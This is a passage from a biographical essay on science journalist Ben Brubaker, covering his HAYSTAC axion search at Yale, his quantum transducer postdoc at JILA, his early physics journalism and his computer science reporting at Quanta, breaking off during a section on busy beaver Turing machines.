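# Ben Brubaker: from experimental physics at Yale to computer science reporting at Quanta Magazine

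## Career in outline and doctoral research at Yale

Ben Brubaker is an American science journalist and former experimental physicist. He is a staff writer at Quanta Magazine, an online publication about mathematics, physics, biology and computer science for general readers. He covers theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can work out and what resources they need. The Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and the basic sciences, launched and funds Quanta but leaves editorial decisions to the magazine's staff.

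His career in outline:

- 2011: physics degree from the University of Chicago, after first thinking he would study history or linguistics.
- The year before graduate school: Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, where he assembled the vacuum system for the Holometer, an experiment that used lasers to look for graininess in space itself.
- Until 2017: PhD in physics at Yale under Steve Lamoreaux, with a dissertation dated December 2017.
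- 2017 to 2021: postdoctoral researcher at JILA, a physics institute in Boulder, Colorado.
- Then: freelance writing about physics.
- October 2022 onwards: Quanta.

Most of these dates come from *About me*, on Brubaker's personal site. *Benjamin Brubaker*, his profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, matches it on the degrees and the start at JILA, but he supplied that information too. His author page at Quanta Magazine, *Ben Brubaker*, has little beyond his job title and a list of articles running to November 2026. Nautilus' *Ben Brubaker* still describes him as a freelancer, which is out of date.

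### Why physicists look for axions

Brubaker's doctoral work was a search for dark matter. Astronomers infer from the motions of stars and galaxies that about 85% of the matter in the universe gives off no light and is not made of atoms. Nobody knows what this matter is. One candidate is the axion, a hypothetical and very light particle. Part of its appeal is that physicists first proposed it to solve an unrelated problem.

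That problem concerns the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. The theory of the force contains a number, θ̄, that sets how differently the force acts on matter and antimatter. A value near 1 would be natural, but experiments put it below 10⁻¹⁰. Brubaker (2018) explains in *First results from the HAYSTAC axion search* that θ̄ is the sum of two independent quantities, so the two would have to cancel to better than one part in ten billion for no known reason.

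In 1977 the theorists Roberto Peccei and Helen Quinn suggested that θ̄ is a field that can change over time, and that it slid towards zero in the early universe. Brubaker compares the mechanism to a feedback loop. The axion is the particle associated with this field. If the axion is light enough, the slide leaves the field oscillating faintly everywhere, and the energy in those oscillations behaves as cold, slow-moving dark matter should.

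The theory does not fix the axion's mass, which makes it hard to design a detector. Brubaker finds that axions could account for all the dark matter at any mass from 5×10⁻¹³ to about 10⁻³ electronvolts, a two-billion-fold range, depending on what happened in the first moments of the universe.

### Turning axions into microwaves

In a strong magnetic field, an axion can turn into a photon, a particle of light. Dark matter axions move slowly, so nearly all of the photon's energy comes from the axion's mass, and the frequency ν of the light follows from

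hν = mc²

where h is Planck's constant, 4.14×10⁻¹⁵ electronvolt-seconds. For an axion of 24 microelectronvolts (µeV), ν is 24×10⁻⁶ divided by 4.14×10⁻¹⁵, or about 5.8 billion cycles per second. That is 5.8 gigahertz (GHz), a microwave frequency that some Wi-Fi routers use.

The physicist Pierre Sikivie proposed a detector for this process in 1983. It later became known as a haloscope, after the halo of dark matter around the galaxy. Brubaker worked on HAYSTAC, the Haloscope at Yale Sensitive to Axion CDM (cold dark matter). The microwave cavity at its centre is a copper-coated metal cylinder about ten inches tall and four across, and it sits inside a 9-tesla magnet.

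Axions are so light and, if they make up dark matter, so numerous that they act together as a wave. In a steady magnetic field, this wave drives an electric field at the same frequency. Even with a 10-tesla magnet, the driven field would be only about 10⁻¹² volts per metre, far too weak to measure directly. A cavity helps because it has a natural frequency, like a bell. When that frequency matches the axion's, each cycle adds to the one before, and the field builds up until losses in the copper walls balance the gain. The quality factor Q, around 10,000 in HAYSTAC, measures how far the field builds up. Brubaker stresses that the cavity doesn't amplify anything, since it is "just a hunk of metal with no external power source".

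Leaving out constants and the details of the antenna, the signal power on resonance is

P ∝ g² ρ ν B² V C Q

Here g is the strength of the axion's coupling to light in a given model and ρ is the density of axions near Earth. The experimenters control the other quantities: the cavity's frequency ν, the magnetic field B, the cavity's volume V, its quality factor Q, and a number C between 0 and 1 for how well the shape of the cavity's electric field matches that of the magnet's field. With HAYSTAC's numbers and a standard axion model, P is about 5×10⁻²⁴ watts. In Yale Scientific's *Needle in a HAYSTAC*, Lamoreaux compared this power to the light that reaches the eye on Earth from a match burning on the Moon.

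A cavity with a Q of 10,000 responds only to frequencies within about one part in 10,000 of its own, and nobody knows the axion's frequency. So the experimenters have to change the cavity's natural frequency slightly, measure, and change it again. In HAYSTAC they do this by turning an off-centre copper rod that fills a quarter of the cavity. Zhong, Al Kenany and colleagues (2018), in *Results from phase 1 of the HAYSTAC microwave cavity axion experiment*, report that changing the frequency by 100 kilohertz (kHz) meant turning the rod by 0.003 degrees, after which it crept for 20 minutes before settling. In the first run the team mostly made its fine steps by sliding in a thin insulating rod instead.

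Heavier axions are harder to find this way because they produce higher-frequency signals, which require a narrower cavity. ADMX, the only earlier experiment sensitive enough to test realistic axion models, used a 200-litre cavity and covered masses from 1.9 to 3.69 µeV. HAYSTAC aimed for masses several times higher with a cavity of about 1.5 litres. A smaller volume weakens the signal, so the team had to compensate, most obviously by reducing noise.

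### Why noise sets the speed of the search

Noise here means random fluctuations that can hide a signal. An axion signal would itself look like a faint hiss, about 5 kHz wide, and no test can tell whether a given photon came from an axion or from the warm wall of the cavity. What the experimenters can do is average. The longer they measure, the more closely the noise settles to a smooth level, until a small, persistent bump stands out above it. The radiometer equation says how long this takes:

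R = (P / k_B T) × √(τ / Δν)

R is the signal-to-noise ratio, P the signal power, k_B Boltzmann's constant, T the total noise expressed as a temperature, τ the measuring time and Δν the width of the axion signal.

The design figures in Brubaker's dissertation illustrate this. At 5 GHz, with noise at twice the quantum minimum (explained below), k_B T is about 6.6×10⁻²⁴ joules. Over a width of 5 kHz, that makes 3.3×10⁻²⁰ watts of noise, about 6,600 times the signal. Reaching an R of 5 then takes about 220,000 seconds, or two and a half days, at a single cavity setting. At that rate, even allowing for overlap between neighbouring settings, HAYSTAC would cover only about 40 megahertz (MHz) a year.

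Searching for axions that couple to light twice as strongly quadruples the signal and cuts the required time by a factor of sixteen. With the overlap, each setting needs only 45 minutes. The estimated speed rises to 600 MHz a year, which Brubaker calls "much more palatable".

The required time also grows as the square of the noise, so halving the noise makes the search four times as fast. But with an ordinary amplifier, which magnifies every part of the wave equally, the noise cannot fall below one quantum, the energy hν of a single photon at the frequency in question. Half of this comes from fluctuations of the field in the cavity, which persist even at absolute zero, and the amplifier adds at least another half. This minimum is called the standard quantum limit. At 5 GHz it corresponds to a temperature of 0.24 degrees above absolute zero, so cooling the apparatus far below that hardly reduces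 the noise any further.

The first haloscope, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the 1980s, had about 280 quanta of noise. HAYSTAC reduced the noise to a few quanta by combining two pieces of equipment that no haloscope had used before. A dilution refrigerator held the cavity at 0.127 degrees above absolute zero, and a Josephson parametric amplifier, a superconducting circuit from quantum computing research, amplified the signal first. A transistor amplifier came next, and Droster and van Bibber (2018), in *HAYSTAC Status, Results, and Plans*, put its noise at about 20 quanta. The search would have been roughly fifty times slower if the transistor amplifier had come first.

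This kind of superconducting amplifier is extremely sensitive to magnetic fields, but a haloscope needs a very strong one. The cavity sat in a field of 90,000 gauss, while the amplifier, in the same cryostat, needed a nearly field-free spot. The team used a compensating coil and nested layers of magnetic and superconducting shielding to reduce the field at the amplifier to about a thousandth of a gauss.

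In March 2016, a power cut at Yale stopped the magnet's cooling. The magnet lost its superconductivity and released 500 kilojoules within seconds, about the energy of a small car at 45 miles per hour. The collapsing field induced currents in the cryostat's copper parts and wrenched them downwards, bending one of the cryostat's plates. In *Research*, on his website, Brubaker compares the bent metal to Salvador Dalí's clocks. The cavity and the amplifier survived, and after repairs the detector worked as well as before.

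### The first result

The first run lasted from January to August 2016, with 110 days of searching and 23 days of follow-up. To check the procedure, the team fed ten fake axion signals into the cavity. Seven showed up clearly, as expected, but a miscalculation had made the other three too weak to do so.

The search flagged 28 frequencies with suspiciously high power. Simulations of pure noise gave 24, plus or minus 5, so the number alone was not evidence of a signal. The team measured each frequency again, for a total of 282 extra hours, and none of the excesses reappeared.

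The run ruled out, at 95% confidence, axions with masses between 23.55 and 24.0 µeV and a coupling to light above about 2×10⁻¹⁴ GeV⁻¹ (inverse gigaelectronvolts). Physicists usually compare such limits with the KSVZ model, named after the theorists Kim, Shifman, Vainshtein and Zakharov. The model adds one heavy quark to the known particles and predicts a definite coupling for each axion mass. HAYSTAC's limit was 2.3 times the predicted coupling.

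So the run would have missed a KSVZ axion. It tested only models with stronger couplings. In units where the KSVZ coupling is 0.97, Brubaker considers values from 0.03 to 4.64 plausible, and the run excluded those above about 2.2. The time required is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the coupling, so reaching the KSVZ coupling with the same equipment would have taken about 28 times as long, or more than eight years instead of 110 days for the same range. The limit also assumes that axions make up all the dark matter near Earth. If they made up only half, the signal would halve and the limit would weaken by about 40%.

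A reader who looks up the experiment may find 2.7 instead of 2.3. Zhong and colleagues give 2.7 for the first two runs together, which cover 23.15 to 24.0 µeV. The most likely reason for the difference is a change in the assumed shape of the signal. The first analysis used the spread of axion speeds as it would look to an observer at rest in the galaxy. Earth moves through the halo, which spreads the signal over a wider band of frequencies and makes it harder to detect. Brubaker had already estimated in an appendix to his dissertation that the wider shape would weaken the limit by 25%, or by 18% if the analysis took it into account from the start. Zhong and colleagues did take it into account, and 2.3 times 1.18 is about 2.7. This match supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the second run also had different noise and a different Q. Droster and van Bibber give 2.7 for the first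 run's narrower range in their abstract but for the full range later on.

The first run covered a range of axion masses only 0.45 µeV wide, half of one percent of the range from 10 to 100 µeV, and axions could also be much lighter or heavier than that. In his dissertation, Brubaker expected a full search to take decades, and on his site he advises readers not to hold their breath. He sees the value of such experiments largely in solving the technical problems that stand in the way of better ones.

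### How close HAYSTAC came to the quantum limit

HAYSTAC's technical achievement was its low noise, which Brubaker has described in stronger and weaker terms. In 2019 he received the American Physical Society's Mitsuyoshi Tanaka Dissertation Award in Experimental Particle Physics. In the accompanying lecture, *Mitsuyoshi Tanaka Dissertation Award Talk*, he called HAYSTAC the first detector with noise performance "limited by the laws of quantum mechanics". On his website, he describes quantum fluctuations as the dominant source of noise. Two years before the prize, in *First results from a microwave cavity axion search at 25 μeV*, he said only that the detector would "approach" quantum-limited performance, and his dissertation abstract also uses "approaching".

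The measurements fit the cautious wording better. In the first run, the total noise at the cavity's resonance, where an axion signal would be strongest, was about 3 quanta, or three times the standard quantum limit. Well away from resonance, it was about 2. The extra quantum, about as much as the unavoidable quantum noise, came from the copper tuning rod. The thin ceramic tubes holding the rod conducted heat so badly that it stayed at 0.6 degrees above absolute zero while everything around it was at 0.127.

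The commonly quoted figure of "twice the quantum limit" refers to the second run, in 2017, and is rounded down slightly. The team had inserted copper rods into the ceramic tubes to conduct heat, which cooled the tuning rod to 0.25 degrees and reduced the noise to 2.3 quanta. The copper also lowered the cavity's Q by 40%. Scanning speed is proportional to Q divided by the square of the noise, so the effects of the lower noise and lower Q cancelled almost exactly.

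"Limited by quantum mechanics" is still a fair description in a looser sense. Even a perfect conventional amplifier and a perfectly cold cavity could have cut the noise of HAYSTAC's first run by a factor of three at most, compared with a possible factor of 280 for the earlier Brookhaven experiment. Any further large reduction in HAYSTAC's noise would have to come from getting around the quantum limit.

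HAYSTAC was a collaboration, and groups at Berkeley, the University of Colorado and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designed and built several of its critical parts. Brubaker was the experiment's first graduate student at Yale, where the detector stood. In the opening chapter of his dissertation, which he wrote for non-physicists, he says his job was to put the parts together and make the whole thing work. He also worked closely with Ling Zhong, another member of the collaboration, to develop the data analysis. He was the first of 20 authors on the paper that announced the result in *Physical Review Letters* in February 2017.

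### HAYSTAC with squeezed microwaves

The dissertation ends with a plan to get around the limit using a technique called squeezing, which HAYSTAC has since carried out. A microwave can be split into two components a quarter of a cycle apart. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for the product of their uncertainties but allows squeezing, which reduces the noise in one component and increases it in the other.

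HAYSTAC's version uses two Josephson parametric amplifiers. The first squeezes the noise entering the cavity from outside. Any axion signal arises inside the cavity, after the squeezing. The second amplifier then magnifies only the quieter of the wave's two components, so it does not have to add the extra half quantum of noise.

Squeezing helps at frequencies on either side of resonance, where most of the noise is reflected from outside the cavity, but not exactly on resonance, where much of the noise comes from the cavity's own walls. The detector becomes sensitive over a wider band at each setting, so the experimenters can cover the same range in less time.

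The gain depends on how much of the squeezed signal survives between the components, because every loss lets ordinary noise back in. Brubaker calculated that the search could go 3.5 times as fast if 81% of the power made it from the first amplifier to the second. Droster and van Bibber reported a measured figure of 69%, which limited the speed-up to a factor of about 2.2. In 2026 Laffan, Sindhwad and colleagues reported in *Results from Axion Search with HAYSTAC* that the best speed-up achieved was a factor of two. That is well short of the original hope, but it halves the running time of a search that takes years. While at JILA, Brubaker kept a small role in this work, on analysis methods and schemes for evading the quantum limit.

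HAYSTAC has still not found an axion. Its exclusions now lie between 16.96 and 24.0 µeV, a span about fifteen times as wide as the first run's, though it may have gaps. According to Laffan and colleagues, the team is now installing a cavity with seven tuning rods instead of one, to search from 22.75 to 30.19 µeV.

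## Postdoctoral research and the move to physics journalism

At JILA, Brubaker switched from particle physics to quantum information science, where noise was again the main obstacle. He worked under Konrad Lehnert and Cindy Regal on a transducer, a device that passes signals between a superconducting circuit and laser light. The project had produced results in 2014 and 2018, before he joined.

### Why link a circuit to a laser

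Many of the leading quantum computers hold their information in superconducting circuits. Each circuit acts as a qubit, which can be 0, 1 or a combination of the two, called a superposition. Superpositions are fragile, so the circuits have to sit in a cryostat a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. The circuits exchange information using microwaves.

In *Why Build a Quantum Transducer?*, Brubaker compares photon energies to explain why microwaves are useless for sending quantum information from one cryostat to another. A 6 GHz microwave photon has an energy of about 2.5×10⁻⁵ electronvolts. Thermal fluctuations at room temperature are about a thousand times larger and scramble the information the photon carries. A near-infrared photon has about 1.2 electronvolts, nearly fifty times the thermal energy, and can travel a long way through optical fibre.

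But light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, too fast for the electrons in a circuit to follow. The JILA team therefore connected the light and the circuit through a membrane that responds to both. The membrane is a tightly stretched square of silicon nitride, half a millimetre wide and 100 nanometres thick, and it vibrates at 1.45 MHz.

### The signal's path

*Optomechanical ground-state cooling in a continuous and efficient electro-optic transducer* (Brubaker, Kindem and colleagues, 2021) describes the device. A superconducting pad on one corner of the membrane faces a split pad on the chip below, and together they form a capacitor in a circuit that resonates at 7.938 GHz. The opposite corner sits in a laser beam that bounces between two mirrors 2.3 millimetres apart. When the membrane moves, it changes the resonant frequencies of both the circuit and the space between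 the mirrors.

A signal gets from the circuit to the light in two steps:

1. The microwave signal arrives at 7.938 GHz. The team also feeds the circuit a strong, steady microwave, called a pump, at a frequency 1.45 MHz lower. Together they push on the membrane at the difference between their frequencies, which is the membrane's own frequency, and it starts to vibrate.
2. The laser is also 1.45 MHz below the resonance of its mirrors. The vibrating membrane raises the frequency of some of the light by 1.45 MHz, and this light carries the signal out.

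### Cooling a membrane to its ground state

Heat makes the membrane vibrate too, and the laser picks up those random vibrations along with the signal. Vibrational energy comes in quanta of size hf, where f is the frequency, so the average number of thermal quanta is roughly

n = k_B T / hf

At 0.04 K, the temperature of the cryostat's base plate, a membrane vibrating at 1.45 MHz would hold about 575 quanta, since k_B T is 5.5×10⁻²⁵ joules and each quantum, hf, is 9.6×10⁻²⁸ joules. The microwave circuit at the same temperature would hold fewer than 0.0001 on average, because each of its quanta has 5,500 times as much energy. In practice the membrane was warmer than the plate. Brubaker and colleagues inferred that it held about 1,000 quanta with the laser on, which corresponds to 0.07 K.

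A refrigerator would have to reach about a ten-thousandth of a degree above absolute zero to bring the average down to one quantum. The team instead used laser cooling, a technique from atomic physics. The laser is tuned 1.45 MHz too low for the mirrors, so a photon fits better between them if it gains exactly one quantum of vibration from the membrane. The photon then leaves with that energy, which cools the membrane slightly, and the same process carries the signal out.

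How cold the membrane gets depends on a weighted average:

n_m = (γn_th + Γ_e n_e + Γ_o n_o) / (γ + Γ_e + Γ_o)

Here γ, Γ_e and Γ_o are the rates at which the membrane exchanges energy with its surroundings, the microwave circuit and the laser light. Each n is the number of quanta the membrane would settle at if it were connected to only one of these. The surroundings are hot, at 1,000 quanta, but they exchange energy with the membrane at only 0.11 Hz, partly because a pattern of pads and thin tethers in the silicon frame blocks vibrations. The laser's rate went up to 3,000 Hz, where the surroundings contribute only about 0.04 quanta and most of the remaining quanta come from the light and the microwave pump.

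With both pumps running, the membrane's motion averaged as little as 0.34 quanta. For thermal motion, that means a 75% chance of finding the membrane in its ground state, the lowest energy state quantum mechanics allows. Brubaker calls this the main result of his postdoctoral research and points out that the membrane contains more than a quadrillion atoms.

### Short of quantum transfer

The transducer's maximum efficiency was 47%, and its lowest added noise was 3.2 photons. Neither was achieved at the setting that cooled the membrane to 0.34 quanta. Efficiency is highest when the membrane exchanges energy with the circuit and the light at equal rates, and strong laser cooling makes those rates unequal. With rates of 100 Hz and 3,000 Hz, the team's formula gives an efficiency of about 5%. Milder cooling, to just under one quantum, allowed 38%. Noise was lowest with even milder cooling, which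 left the membrane at 1.5 quanta.

Added noise is measured as if it had entered with the signal, so a single photon would have been accompanied by about three photons' worth of noise. Transferring quantum states faithfully requires less than about one photon of added noise. Brubaker acknowledges on his website that the device did not reach that level, though he considers it "very close to the threshold". That description is fair, given that the device was ten times less noisy than its predecessor.

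Only 1.0 of the 3.2 photons of noise came from the membrane's thermal motion, so cooling the membrane further would not have been enough to bring the total below one photon. The microwave circuit contributed 1.4 photons and smaller sources the rest. The gap between the capacitor pads had come out at 830 nanometres instead of the intended 300, so the circuit needed a strong pump, which made it noisy. The team expected a normal gap to bring the noise below one photon.

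The design did have the practical advantage of running continuously. Several rival devices had operated in the ground state, and two had brought the added noise below one photon, but they pulsed their lasers to limit the heating. Most of these devices were on for less than a thousandth of the time and converted fewer than one photon in 100,000.

The team also used the transducer in its existing form to read the state of a superconducting qubit. *Non-destructive optical readout of a superconducting qubit* (Delaney, Urmey and colleagues, 2021) lists Brubaker as fourth of eight authors. The team sent a microwave pulse through a cavity containing a qubit, whose state changed the phase of the pulse. The transducer then converted the pulse to light, which a detector measured. The readout fidelity was about 0.4 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, or a correct result about 70% of the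 time. The laser had no measurable effect on how long the qubit kept its superpositions.

Reading a qubit is much easier than transferring its state, because the pulse can contain hundreds of photons and the readout still works if most of them are lost. In this experiment nearly all of them were lost, and the overall quantum efficiency, which combines losses and noise, was about 8×10⁻⁴. The efficiency was low partly because the 15-microsecond pulse was too short for the transducer, which responds only to a band a few kilohertz wide. A piezoelectric device in *Optical readout of a superconducting qubit using a piezo-optomechanical transducer* (2023) had a bandwidth of 4.7 MHz, more than a thousand times as wide, but converted only about 2% of the signal at the readout frequency.

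### Starting to write

Brubaker began writing for non-physicists before he left physics, in the opening chapter of his dissertation. The third item in the dissertation's bibliography is a Quanta essay by the physicist Frank Wilczek.

In December 2020, while still at JILA, Brubaker started a blog called Measuring in Reflection. The name refers to a laboratory technique in which researchers send a probe at something and learn about it from what bounces back. In *About Measuring in Reflection*, he argues that most physics blogs concentrate on what physicists study, and says he wants to explain how they study it. By the time he joined Quanta's staff, he had published nine posts on subjects such as axion detectors, units of measurement and experimental error.

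Brubaker began publishing articles in other outlets two months after he started the blog. He lists 11 from before his staff job: six for Quanta, two for Scientific American and one each for three others.

| Date | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2021 | The Conversation | Quantum technology in the search for dark matter |
| 10 March 2021 | Scientific American | Gravity between very small masses |
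| 20 July 2021 | Quanta | Bell's theorem |
| 26 January 2022 | Quanta | Resonance |
| 28 February 2022 | Quanta | The missing "cosmic dawn" signal |
| 3 May 2022 | Quanta | Quantum uncertainty in measurement |
| 4 May 2022 | Scientific American | A radio map of the cosmic web |
| 15 June 2022 | Quanta | A wheel that rolls uphill |
| 24 August 2022 | Physics Today | Neutral-atom quantum computing |
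| 31 August 2022 | Lawrence Berkeley National Lab | Pairing in mirror nuclei |
| 15 September 2022 | Quanta | Predicting tipping points in chaotic systems |

The first two articles overlapped with the postdoc, and The Conversation introduced him as a Boulder researcher. The Bell's theorem article came out around the time he left Boulder, but it is unclear which came first, because he wrote on 23 June 2022 that he had left nearly a year earlier. The other eight came out while he was a freelancer.

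Brubaker gives no reason in his biography for leaving research. When he introduced the blog, he wrote that he had been flinging himself at experimental physics for about a decade and wanted to share what he had learned, which explains only why he started writing.

### The tardigrade and the qubit

Brubaker's most combative piece from this period concerns the kind of circuit he had worked with at JILA. In *Entanglement between superconducting qubits and a tardigrade*, Lee, Tan and colleagues (2021) claimed to have entangled a microscopic animal with two qubits. Entangled systems share a quantum state that cannot be captured by describing each part separately. The team placed a dried, dormant tardigrade on one qubit, cooled it to below 0.01 K, and revived it after 420 hours in the cold.

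They presented two main pieces of evidence. The qubit's frequency was 3.271 GHz without the tardigrade and 3.263 GHz with it. They also entangled this qubit with a second one and measured the joint state, which matched the intended state with 82% fidelity. But they never measured the tardigrade separately from the qubit beneath it. To separate the two, they modelled the charges in the animal as a set of quantum oscillators, and in that model any coupling, however weak, leaves the tardigrade entangled.

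In *Frequency Shifts Do Not Imply Quantum Entanglement*, Brubaker accepts that the two qubits were entangled, which was nothing new, and focuses on the frequency shift. He starts with a weight bouncing on a spring. Its frequency depends only on the spring's stiffness and the mass, so placing a tardigrade on the weight lowers the frequency very slightly. The same classical formula still gives the frequency when the system is cold enough to show quantum behaviour.

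A resonant circuit obeys the same mathematics, with

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

where L is the inductance and C the capacitance. Any insulating material near the circuit raises C. The measured shift was a quarter of one percent, so an increase in capacitance of about half a percent would account for it. The tardigrade's being alive makes no difference. As Brubaker put it on Twitter, in a remark that appears in Cosmos' *Did scientists really quantum entangle tardigrades*, a speck of dust "would have a similar effect".

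He then explains that, as evidence, Lee's team would have needed a numerical prediction from a quantum model, another from a classical model, and a measurement that fitted only the quantum prediction. Their quantum model gave no number for the shift. Brubaker also reports a more basic objection from Jay Gambetta, who worked on superconducting quantum computers at IBM. Gambetta said that qubit frequencies often drift when the apparatus warms up and cools down again, and the team had done only one cooldown with the tardigrade and one without. Brubaker could have pressed this objection further, but the second qubit's frequency barely changed between the cooldowns, and he thinks the tardigrade probably caused most of the shift.

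The physicist Natelson (2021), in *No, a tardigrade was not meaningfully entangled with a qubit*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. He argued that the team's reasoning would also make the qubits entangled with the silicon chip they sit on. He would have accepted the claim if the team had coupled the qubit to something like the motion of the whole animal.

Vlatko Vedral, an Oxford physicist who co-wrote the tardigrade paper, replied to the critics in *A Microscopic Quantum Model For the Experiment Coupling Qubits to a Tardigrade* (Vedral, 2021). He argues that the forces behind the frequency shift are fundamentally quantum and that realistic models of them imply entanglement. But he concedes that a change in refractive index is enough to account for the shift, and that conclusive proof of entanglement would require measuring the tardigrade independently, which nobody could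 yet do. This grants Brubaker's main point, that the frequency shift is not evidence of entanglement between animal and circuit. Brubaker's argument does not rule out some entanglement at the microscopic level.

Brubaker criticises journalists for hyping unpublished work, but he holds the scientists mainly responsible for the exaggeration.

### The missing cosmic dawn

Eight weeks later he reported on another disputed measurement, this time quoting other people's judgements instead of giving his own. In *An absorption profile centred at 78 megahertz in the sky-averaged spectrum* (2018), the team behind EDGES, a radio antenna in the Australian outback, had announced a dip in the brightness of the radio sky, which they interpreted as a trace of the first stars.

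Brubaker's *Four Years On, New Experiment Sees No Sign of ‘Cosmic Dawn’* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) describes an attempt to confirm this. Hydrogen absorbs and emits radio waves 21 centimetres long. In the early universe, absorption and emission balanced, so hydrogen clouds were effectively invisible. Ultraviolet light from the first stars then made the gas absorb more than it emitted, until X-rays from around the first black holes heated it and reversed the change. The expansion of the universe has since stretched these waves, about eighteenfold for the EDGES signal, so the dip caused by the absorption should appear at a wavelength of several metres.

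EDGES found a dip near 4 metres, but it was more than twice as deep as standard models allow (Murray, 2025, *The EDGES measurement disfavors an excess radio background during the cosmic dawn*). Some theorists proposed that dark matter had cooled the hydrogen. Brubaker describes how faint reflections from the edges of a 30-metre-wide metal screen on the ground around the antenna could instead produce a similar dip if the team's correction for them was slightly off. The EDGES team had seen the dip in nearly two years of data and with two instruments, but the instruments had the same design and stood 150 metres apart, so they could have had the same fault.

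The Indian SARAS team avoided the screen by floating their antenna on a Styrofoam raft on a lake, more than 100 metres from anything that could reflect radio waves sideways. In 15 hours of observations, they saw no such dip. In *On the detection of a cosmic dawn signal in the radio background* (2021), they reject the best-fitting EDGES signal with 95.3% confidence and conclude that it did not come from the sky. Including the uncertainty in the shape of the EDGES dip lowers the confidence to 90.4% in *Astrophysical Constraints from the SARAS3 non-detection of the Cosmic Dawn* (2022).

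Brubaker's article is more cautious than the SARAS team's own conclusion. The radio astronomer Aaron Parsons expected the result to hold up, while Cynthia Chiang, who was leading another search, thought it too early to say which team was right. Brubaker also notes that a shallower dip might still exist. He omits the 95.3% confidence level, which would have shown readers why the question was still open. That level leaves roughly a one-in-twenty chance of error even if the antenna worked perfectly. Judd Bowman, a leader of EDGES, doubted that it had, and said in Scientific American that SARAS might suffer from many of the same systematic problems. In 2025, Murray, who joined the EDGES collaboration after the original announcement, was still working on what the signal could mean.

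### Atoms as qubits

Brubaker could assume more knowledge from readers of Physics Today, who are largely physicists. In *Versatile neutral atoms emerge as an intriguing quantum computing platform*, Brubaker (2022) reports on quantum computers that use single atoms as qubits. Tightly focused laser beams called optical tweezers hold the atoms in a vacuum and move them.

Neutral atoms hardly affect one another, so researchers can pack them closely, but a computer needs its qubits to interact. A laser pulse makes two neighbouring atoms interact by exciting one of them to a Rydberg state, in which an electron orbits far from the nucleus. The excited atom's strong electric field then stops the laser from exciting its neighbour. Since it is impossible to tell which atom absorbed the energy, the two share a single excitation and are entangled.

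The article reported a shift to qubits made from strontium and ytterbium atoms. Earlier machines mostly used elements such as rubidium, which have one outer electron, whose spin makes the qubit sensitive to stray magnetic fields. Strontium and ytterbium have two outer electrons that pair off, which leaves the spin of the nucleus well isolated. The company Atom Computing had stored information in strontium nuclei for more than 20 seconds, over a thousand times longer than was typical for the earlier qubits. Groups at Princeton and Boulder had learned to control similar qubits in ytterbium-171, which is simpler to use because its nucleus has two spin states instead of strontium-87's ten.

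A long storage time doesn't make a good computer if the operations are inaccurate, and Brubaker reports that entanglement between neutral atoms was still less reliable than in trapped ions or superconducting circuits. But all three scientists he quotes build neutral-atom devices, and unlike his cosmic dawn report, the article includes no outside critics. Its optimism about size, at least, soon looked justified. He had described arrays of more than 100 atoms, and Atom Computing announced a machine with almost 1,200 qubits in November 2023, according to *Quantum computing enters the atomic realm* in Optics & Photonics News.

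## Reporting on theoretical computer science at Quanta

In *What I Learned Covering Computer Science in 2024*, a newsletter for Quanta's readers, Brubaker (2024) recalls that he knew "next to nothing" about computer science when he started at the magazine. His programming as a physicist had mostly consisted of hunting for bugs in badly documented code, and he wasn't sure that theoretical computer science would be any more interesting. Two years in, he was still learning something new with every story.

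Brubaker covers theoretical computer science, which deals with algorithms, the precise step-by-step procedures that computers (and people) follow to solve problems. He rarely writes about software, cybersecurity or gadgets, the topics people tend to guess when they hear that he writes about computer science.

Quanta Magazine published 49 articles by Brubaker between November 2022 and early November 2026, about one a month. By a rough sort, 12 are about quantum computing and quantum information, the topics closest to his old research, and 10 are about AI. The other 27 cover complexity theory, algorithms, cryptography and the people who work on them.

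In March 2024, Brubaker joined a panel on writing about theoretical computer science at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. The other speakers were the writers Alex Bellos and Ananyo Bhattacharya and the computer scientist Sampath Kannan, according to the event description in Theoretically Speaking's *Communicating Algorithmic Science to the Public* (2024). Brubaker wrote in his newsletter that he talked about the challenges of covering theory as a journalist and how he makes abstract topics accessible. He added that the field's questions are "often quite simple" once you strip away the notation and acronyms.

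The answers are harder to simplify. Three of his articles are about finding the shortest routes through a network. Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard algorithm for this in 1956. In the newsletter, Brubaker wrote that researchers had proved by the 1980s that no other approach was faster in the worst case. Eight months later, he reported on a faster algorithm. The older proof applies only to algorithms that rank destinations by distance, and the new algorithm avoids the full ranking. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2025), in *Complexity Year in Review*, gives its running time as m(log n)^(2/3) for a network with n junctions and m roads. Dijkstra's algorithm takes about m + n log n steps. With a million junctions, log n is about 20 and (log n)^(2/3) is about 7, so the new algorithm is faster, in theory, when there are few roads per junction.

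### Turing machines and the busy beaver game

Both stories described below depend on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing used in the 1930s to define computation. It reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed list of rules. In *Alan Turing Knew the Power and Limits of Computing*, Brubaker (2025) explains that Turing defined computing as whatever these machines can do.

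Here is a machine with two rules, A and B:

| Rule | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | keep 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | keep 1, move right, halt |

Starting with rule A on a tape full of 0s, the machine halts after six steps and leaves four 1s behind. Other machines never halt. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will halt.

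In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this problem into a game. The busy beaver is the machine that runs longest from a blank tape among all machines with n rules that eventually halt, and BB(n) is the number of steps it takes. The machine above is the two-rule busy beaver, so BB(2) is 6. BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107.

If you know BB(n), you can tell whether any n-rule machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still going after that will never stop. So no algorithm can work out BB(n) for every n, since it would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. The numbers are also linked to open problems elsewhere in mathematics, such as Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Programmers have built a 25-rule machine that checks the even numbers in turn and halts only if it finds an exception. Anyone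 who proved the value of BB(25) would have to settle whether that machine halts.

### How amateurs found the fifth number

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-rule machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody could show that this was the longest run of any five-rule machine that halts, because that meant proving that every machine still running at that point would run for ever. One researcher predicted in 1990 that there would never be a proof.

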